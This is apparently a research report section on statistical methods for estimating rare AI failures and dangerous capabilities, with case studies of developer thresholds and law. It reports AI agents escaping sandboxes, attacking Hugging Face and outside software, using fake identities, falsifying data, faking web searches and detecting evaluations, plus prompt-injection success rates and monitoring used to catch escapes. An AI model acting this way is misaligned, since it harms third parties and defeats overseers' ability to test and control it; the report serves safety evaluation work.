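Elicitation matters most for models that people can download, because users can train them further. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

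The resulting versions performed worse than o3, a non-downloadable OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High level. The results contributed to the decision to release the models.

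This approach addresses the main weakness of a default setup. OpenAI also had better training methods than most attackers, so its failure to reach the High level is fairly strong evidence that most attackers couldn't have reached it at the time. It is weaker evidence that nobody could reach it with the same model two years later, using new tools and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that they largely lose this advantage once attackers have the model itself.

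### Early warning

An evaluator who can detect a 1% success rate may find a dangerous capability before it becomes reliable. In the earlier time-horizon example, a model's success rate rose from 1% to 10% and then to 32% as its horizon doubled twice. Ten attempts would have a 10% chance of revealing the capability at the first stage, 65% at the second and 98% at the third. Three hundred attempts would have a 95% chance at the first stage. At AISI's estimate of 4.2 months per doubling on software tasks, the 300-attempt test would usually reveal the capability at least four months earlier than the ten-attempt test.

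But this warning depends on gradual progress. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the warning can fail. The gap between the first signs and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the time between tests, or both may appear together because the same improvement caused them. Results on AISI's Zero Energy network also jumped suddenly, without early warning.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests are insensitive or come too late. They place capabilities on a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and let AI systems move up it over time. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance that they miss a system that has passed a threshold T and reached level y is

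exp(−k × (y − T))

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The table shows the chance that each set still hasn't detected that systems have crossed the threshold by the time they reach level 10.

| Situation | Less sensitive tests | More sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, constant sensitivity | Just under 10% | Close to zero |
| Threshold at 5, sensitivity drops sharply above 6 | 40% | About 10% |
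| Threshold above the drop | Over 80% | Over 80% |

In the last case, even excellent tests at lower levels don't help. A developer might test ordinary hacking skills thoroughly and still miss a system that can take over a whole network, because the tests don't cover that level of ability.

Less sensitive tests also detect danger later. If danger rises by one level per period and sensitivity stays constant, the better tests detect the crossing after half a period on average, and the weaker ones after a period and a half (leaving out the cases where they never detect it). An evaluator who puts all the effort into tests above the threshold can't see systems approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between the most severe dangers and those just beyond what current systems can do.

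Delay makes good tests harder to build because developers who start late have less time and know less about how quickly the danger is growing. In one of the paper's simulations, competition causes investment in new tests to fall as systems improve. The estimates are accurate at first, which may reassure people, but they become badly wrong just after systems cross the threshold.

The percentages come from invented sensitivities, and the model assumes no false alarms and a single scale for every kind of danger. Bova and colleagues explain that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely today's tests are to miss a dangerous system, but it shows where a gap in testing would do the most damage.

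### Why a failure says less than a success

One verified success proves that a model can do a task under the test conditions, but no number of failures proves that it can't. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, evaluations can establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, because better prompts, tools or training might still turn failure into success.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a 40% chance that the test setup would hide it completely if it did. After an unlimited number of failures, the chance that the model has the capability is still

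(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

More attempts with the same setup can't bring this probability below 9%. If better elicitation cut the chance that the setup hides the capability from 40% to 10%, the probability after the same run of failures would be about 2%. After several hundred failures, an evaluator should therefore usually spend the remaining budget on a different setup.

To assess misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do. That is a demanding standard when the attackers are governments, but evaluators can probably meet it for amateurs. Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem much harder for a misaligned system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or deliberately fail the tests.

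Evaluators need to check successes too, because a faulty scoring program or a mistake in the test environment can produce a false one. They can examine the record of a successful run and try to repeat it, but they have no such record for a capability that never appeared. For this reason, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has asked for harder tests that can "rule in" serious risks, so that a strong result would be convincing evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

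## How can probabilities too small to observe be estimated?

Even a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response matters for a model that receives millions of queries a day, but tests of ordinary size can't detect a rate that low. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no "misgrading" in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or a thousand cases in a million runs.

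Estimating a rare event's probability takes even more samples than ruling the event out. If an event has probability p, then n samples contain np events on average, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 events, or about 100 million samples if p is one in a million.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate probabilities too small to observe directly. They can make the event more common and correct for the change, or measure milder or more frequent events and extrapolate.

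### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses a second model in which the event is common. Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model that was more likely to answer harmful requests. For each request, they drew k responses from the altered version and had another model judge which were harmful. They then weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The estimated probability of a harmful response from the original is

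(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the response's probability in the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered model. A language model assigns a probability to every token it generates, so anyone with access to both models can calculate p and q.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the altered version gives it once in five. Among 500 responses from the altered version, about 100 will be that answer. Each one counts for 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A test with 500 responses from the original model would miss the answer 95% of the time.

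With plain repeated sampling, even the safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the 313 requests, up from 0.3% with one answer each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Repetition also changed which model looked safer. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B started level. Angell and colleagues report that Llama then gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but that the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

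Taking 10,000 samples per request means generating more than three million responses per model. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The method's weak point is the choice of altered model. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions if the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 responses. A test with 500 samples will almost always miss the second kind and give an estimate of 0.0001, half the true rate. In about one test in 200, an answer of the second kind will appear with a weight of 10, raising the estimate to about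 0.02, a hundred times too high.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates only against counts from 10,000 samples, and excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples. The check therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000. For one request, they estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer, which is too small to feasibly confirm by direct sampling.

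Small changes in wording can also make a rare answer common. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user could get.

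Estimates for many wordings are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of wordings whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one wording in a thousand exceeds τ, someone who tries a thousand wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rewrites and used that estimate to predict the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately.

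### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

A second model can also show how the rate of harmful answers changes between a less safe version and the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended the predictions of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a variant that complies with harmful requests much more often. At α = 0 the blend is the less safe variant, and at α = 1 it is the original. Once the rate of harmful answers P(α) was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line:

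log P(α) ≈ c − sα

where c and s are constants for a given request. Researchers can measure the rate at values of α where harmful answers are still common, then extend the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold with every 0.2, so the estimate for the original model is 0.01%.

The 30-fold reduction in the title refers to an easier task than measuring a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that had received no harmful answer in 100 attempts and tested how well each method could separate those that received at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that received none. Extrapolation was as accurate as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison drew samples straight from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues had first searched for an altered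 version that gave stable estimates. The results cover only one small model.

Reichherzer and colleagues apply a similar idea to two versions of a model, one from before and one from after further training meant to make a failure rarer. Starting from the trained版 version, they reverse the change that training made and keep moving in that direction, past the earlier version, until the failure is common. In one example, developers had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples from the trained model would typically contain no failures, but 124 of 1,024 samples failed at the point the researchers chose along this path.

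To extrapolate from a single point, they also need the slope of the line. They use the fact that

slope of log P(α) = average slope of log p(x) over the failed responses x

where p(x) is the probability of response x at that value of α. The models' own token probabilities give the right-hand side, so one batch of responses is enough to estimate both the failure rate and its slope. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

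The line may not stay straight outside the measured range, and Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy in their first example to luck. But extrapolation can be more reliable than importance sampling when failures take several forms. Importance sampling was more accurate on one-line pieces of code, whose failures all looked alike. On longer functions, whose failures varied more, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model did not always produce the same mix of failures as the original.

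*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without needing a second one. It periodically shifts effort towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the rare event. In weighted-ensemble methods, copies of an unfinished response share its weight, so extra copies don't inflate the estimate. The researchers use signals inside the model to pick promising responses, so they still need more than ordinary user access.

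### Subset simulation

Engineers developed subset simulation to estimate small probabilities of failure. It divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If Fⱼ means that the severity reaches at least level j, and level m is the target, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

Suppose three successive levels each have a conditional probability of 0.1, and 40 of 200 samples at the third level reach the target. The estimate is 0.1³ × 40/200 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The milestone method for dangerous tasks also multiplies conditional probabilities, but its levels are stages of a task.

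Eshra and colleagues' version, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 randomly generated prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most severe responses. It makes small random changes to these to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the severity below the threshold. It then keeps the most severe tenth and repeats the process.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the samples above the last one reached 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore about 0.1³ × 0.335, or 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations, in which direct sampling would have found about one such response. Eshra and colleagues also advertise results from "as few as 200 evaluations", but that figure applies only to events with an estimated probability of at least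 10%, which they measured by ordinary sampling.

RareTrap requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Its prompts come from a mathematical process based on another model's vocabulary, not from users, so its probabilities are not rates in real use. Changing that other model changed the estimate greatly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced excessively long responses to 54.5% of prompts drawn from one model's distribution and 0.93% of prompts drawn from another's. Comparisons between models are fair only if all of them are tested on the same distribution, and even then the ranking may not hold for ordinary prompts.

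The method also needs a severity scale that distinguishes near misses from outputs nowhere near the target. Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition, which have such a scale, but many other harms don't. If a model refuses a thousand versions of a request in the same words and then complies fully with the next, the refusals don't show which changes to the request bring it closer to complying. The researchers' estimates agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

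*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities over rising levels, to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, because the search finds no input that triggers them.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

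Developers often test a few thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst queries in a small test to forecast how bad the worst ones will be in a much larger deployment.

They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches, so that the worst of n queries will typically be close to it. Their forecast assumes a power law:

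−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

The researchers fit the constants C and c to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to a larger n. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern, though it also allows others.

Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four, and the power law implies that it halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

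| Number of queries | Typical elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the forecast implies that someone will eventually find a query that works about a third of the time.

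Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on several Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 50 means forecasts were typically 50 times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of concentrating on the highest.

| What they forecast | Power-law method | Simpler method |
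|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the forecasts were still off by less than two percentage points on average. The power-law method is less likely to give false reassurance than the simpler one, because it underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72%.

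The researchers could measure elicitation probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million because they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. This takes little compute, but it misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the response. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

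They also forecast how often different instructions from businesses would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For the worst instructions, the average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points when none of the tested instructions had pushed the probability of such an answer above 50%, which is when forecasts matter most.

The main assumption is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they learn which phrasings work, and ordinary users may break it when a new model can do new things. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the curve a million times beyond the data.

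### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations to get more realistic inputs. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next response. Their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave is the share of these responses that an automated grader marks as misbehaviour.

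They applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

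Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The largest error concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most such errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

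Models may behave differently if they can tell they are being tested, and simulation makes it harder for them to tell. When asked to classify records of its own work, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It labelled simulated conversations as evaluations about as often as real ones.

But the method relies on direct sampling, so it can't measure very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for their overrepresentation, which would be importance sampling over inputs. Even that wouldn't reveal a danger from a new ability if nobody had used the old model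 in a way that called for that ability.

### Estimating from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed estimating the risk of catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Researchers would analyse the patterns of activity inside the model and calculate the probability of a dangerous combination. In the Center's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

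The estimate depends on the assumption that the 20 features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar flaw in its own method, which models one layer of the network at a time. If two layers calculate the same complicated yes-or-no answer and the network then checks whether the answers match, they always will. The method can't detect that both answers come from the same calculation, so it treats them as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

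The approach might eventually reveal a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. Such a model could occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, perhaps too rarely for any search to find an example. An estimate from its internals would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish it from a model that never chooses to cause a catastrophe. However, when the center described the idea, its experiments had not yet outperformed methods based on importance sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows progress on simple networks, but its method has good guarantees only for untrained networks.

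### What each method assumes about inputs

The rate of an event in real use depends on how often each input occurs and how likely the event is after it:

overall rate = Σ (frequency of input x) × (probability of the event, given x)

If one query in 100,000 is a harmful request, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 of those requests, the overall rate is 1 in 100 million. The methods mostly differ in how they choose or estimate the frequencies.

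| Method | Inputs | How researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A fixed list of requests | Counts from 10,000 direct samples per request |
| Extrapolation from a less safe variant | A fixed prompt or set of prompts | Direct counts, down to about 1 in 100,000 |
| Subset simulation | Artificial prompts from a known distribution | Direct sampling in four cases |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Test queries like those after release | Larger sets of queries from the same source |
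| Deployment simulation | Recent conversations like future ones | Real conversations after release |
| Estimation from internals | Any distribution that researchers can specify | No advantage yet over importance sampling |

None of these methods can make up for a distribution that leaves out the dangerous inputs. For the model that gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code, importance sampling on English requests could have correctly produced an estimate close to zero. Deployment simulation would have found the problem only if users of the previous model had written in Morse code.

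Measuring very rare events also requires a very accurate grader. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, and the true rate of harm is one in a million, about 99% of the flagged responses will be harmless. Human reviewers can check the flagged responses, but they won't see harmful ones that the grader missed.

### Propensity or capability?

So far, researchers have mostly used these methods to measure propensity. Deployment simulation measures how a model tends to behave with ordinary users, few of whom ask it to do anything both dangerous and difficult. The experiments on harmful requests mainly measure how often a model's refusals fail. A low failure rate doesn't show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, and someone who can remove its safeguards may get harmful answers much more often.

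Several of the methods could measure capability if researchers counted successes at a dangerous task instead of harmful answers. For importance sampling, they could give the model hints that make success more likely, then weight each successful attempt by how likely the model was to make it without the hints. For subset simulation, they could define severity as the number of stages the model completes in a network attack. For extreme-value forecasting, they could use the success rates of many different prompts to predict the success rate of the best prompt in a much larger set.

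Importance sampling would be difficult on long tasks because it multiplies a ratio of probabilities for every token the model writes, and an attack may take millions of tokens. If the model with hints is on average 1% more likely than the original to write each token of a successful attempt, an attempt of only 10,000 tokens has a weight of about 10⁻⁴³. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on a few unusual attempts with much larger weights. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason at length before answering, so their savings may not carry over to the tasks where a rare success would matter most.

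## How much weight do developers and governments give to rare events now?

Most developers don't need estimates of such small probabilities to decide whether to release a model, because their safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds rather than the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues proposed. A developer starts with a possible disaster, identifies the ability that would enable it, and adds safeguards once a model has that ability. The model's average score isn't part of how the threshold is defined.

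### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition includes a success rate, so a model that managed the second only once in fifty attempts might still qualify.

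On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. The evidence included both an average score and individual successes. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During the second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

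These two kinds of evidence can look very different. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes outside tests in which the model solved fewer than half of the medium and hard challenges and none of the hardest. While attempting them, it also found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software. The share of harder challenges solved would not, on its own, have revealed those discoveries.

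OpenAI began to take precautions before it was sure the Critical level had been reached. In August, it wrote only that it "cannot rule out" that level. Ordinary expected-harm reasoning can justify acting on a possibility, even for a risk-neutral developer. Safeguards that would prevent a harm 1,000 times as large as their cost are worth having once the chance of that harm exceeds 0.1%. *Path to Astra* contains no such calculation, only the judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

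As a precaution, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back one large training run until 28 August. New monitoring increased computing needs by about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions. The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so guarding against a rare attack may disrupt ordinary users' work.

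### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons and much more capable users. Neither threshold depends on what share of users would benefit, so an average over all users is irrelevant to both.

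Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist.

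As worded, the CB-2 threshold can exclude a model that gives a large benefit to a few dangerous users. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both human-run and automated tests and again concluded that the model fell short. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, criticises the dependence on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of dated from May. Tests with experts address the real question more directly, but they are slow, so a developer that releases models every few weeks can't easily repeat them on each one.

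Anthropic is more cautious about CB-1. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. Treating a model as having crossed a threshold lets the company add safeguards without first proving that the danger exists.

### Counting serious acts in ordinary work

Developers publish a *system card*, a report of test results, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives unusually exact figures for rare misbehaviour. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a deployment simulation, and an automated monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an act that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 means the act is part of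 a broader misaligned plan.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would result in roughly 630 serious acts. Neither model received a level 4 flag, but by the rule of three, Astra's true rate of level 4 acts could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks.

Readers can do this arithmetic only because the card gives the counts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published the same day, reports that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol but gives neither rate. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether the rate was halved from 20% or from 0.1%, which would leave very different risks.

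The card also reports results for repeated attempts. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Low rates of misbehaviour are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing Astra. In one task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra could reason, its reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

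### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in ten of those runs, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that several cases had come close to causing it.

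Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. None of this showed in the exercise's scores. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff then read the records.

The conditions made such actions more likely than in normal use. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Mistakes in some task instructions also made the problem seem impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

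The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but that rate is a poor estimate of how often agents would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. AISI can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside these conditions, or how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

### Which of two models is safer?

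AISI then built a safer test of the same behaviour, in which other language models simulated the internet. Agents attempted difficult security exercises after earlier attempts had failed, again with the cybersecurity filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

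The system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12%), possibly because it covers a different set of runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. At that rate, there would still be about 40 attacks in 10,000 such runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real network could be better or worse.

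The tests rank the two OpenAI models in opposite orders.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 flags on staff coding tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at level 3 or above on the same tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's test | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks safer on the first three and more dangerous on the last. To combine them, an evaluator needs to know how often the situation in AISI's test arises and how much harm an attack would do. Suppose one real task in 100,000 is like AISI's test, and the simulated rates hold for those tasks. Astra's advantage on ordinary tasks is about 0.072 percentage points, and its disadvantage on the rare ones is 22.9 points. Astra's expected harm would then be higher if an attack on outside software did more than about 310 times as much harm as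 a typical level 3 act. That much harm is plausible for software with millions of users, but most of these attacks might fail, as the real one did in July.

### Could averages have predicted the Hugging Face attack?

The published reports suggest that an average over ordinary work would have given little warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later took the hardest of these problems and planted a decoy, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding system. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, yet it had received a serious flag on only 0.135% of ordinary coding tasks.

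The two rates measure different things, but the gap between them is very large. If one such problem were mixed into every 1,000 ordinary tasks, the overall rate of serious acts would rise only from 0.135% to about 0.19%. The behaviour was common on only a few inputs, and five runs on those would have had a 98% chance of revealing it.

However, OpenAI built the decoy test after the attack, when it already knew which problems to use. The result shows that a targeted test could have found the behaviour, but not that anyone would have thought to run one beforehand. Astra never attacked the decoy, but OpenAI warns in the system card that this does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Tests of one agent at a time would also have missed the communication between agents during the incident. OpenAI is now developing tests for such communication.

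Monitoring may have been a better defence than prediction. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay of a known attack is an easy test, but the system also detected a new incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

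### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. It defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that doesn't depend on an average score or a measured chance of harm.

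The code of practice that accompanies the act goes further, because companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But they may give the estimates in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. One company could use "unlikely" for a 1 in 10 chance and another for a 1 in 10,000 chance, although for harm of the same severity, the expected harm is a thousand times greater in the first case.

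California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks, but the law does not require a numerical probability.

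The words "single incident" give concentrated harm extra weight. A model that contributed to 60 deaths in one attack would meet the numerical test, but one that contributed to 60 deaths in separate incidents would not. Lawmakers may have chosen this wording because other laws already deal with smaller harms.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act does not require a numerical probability either.

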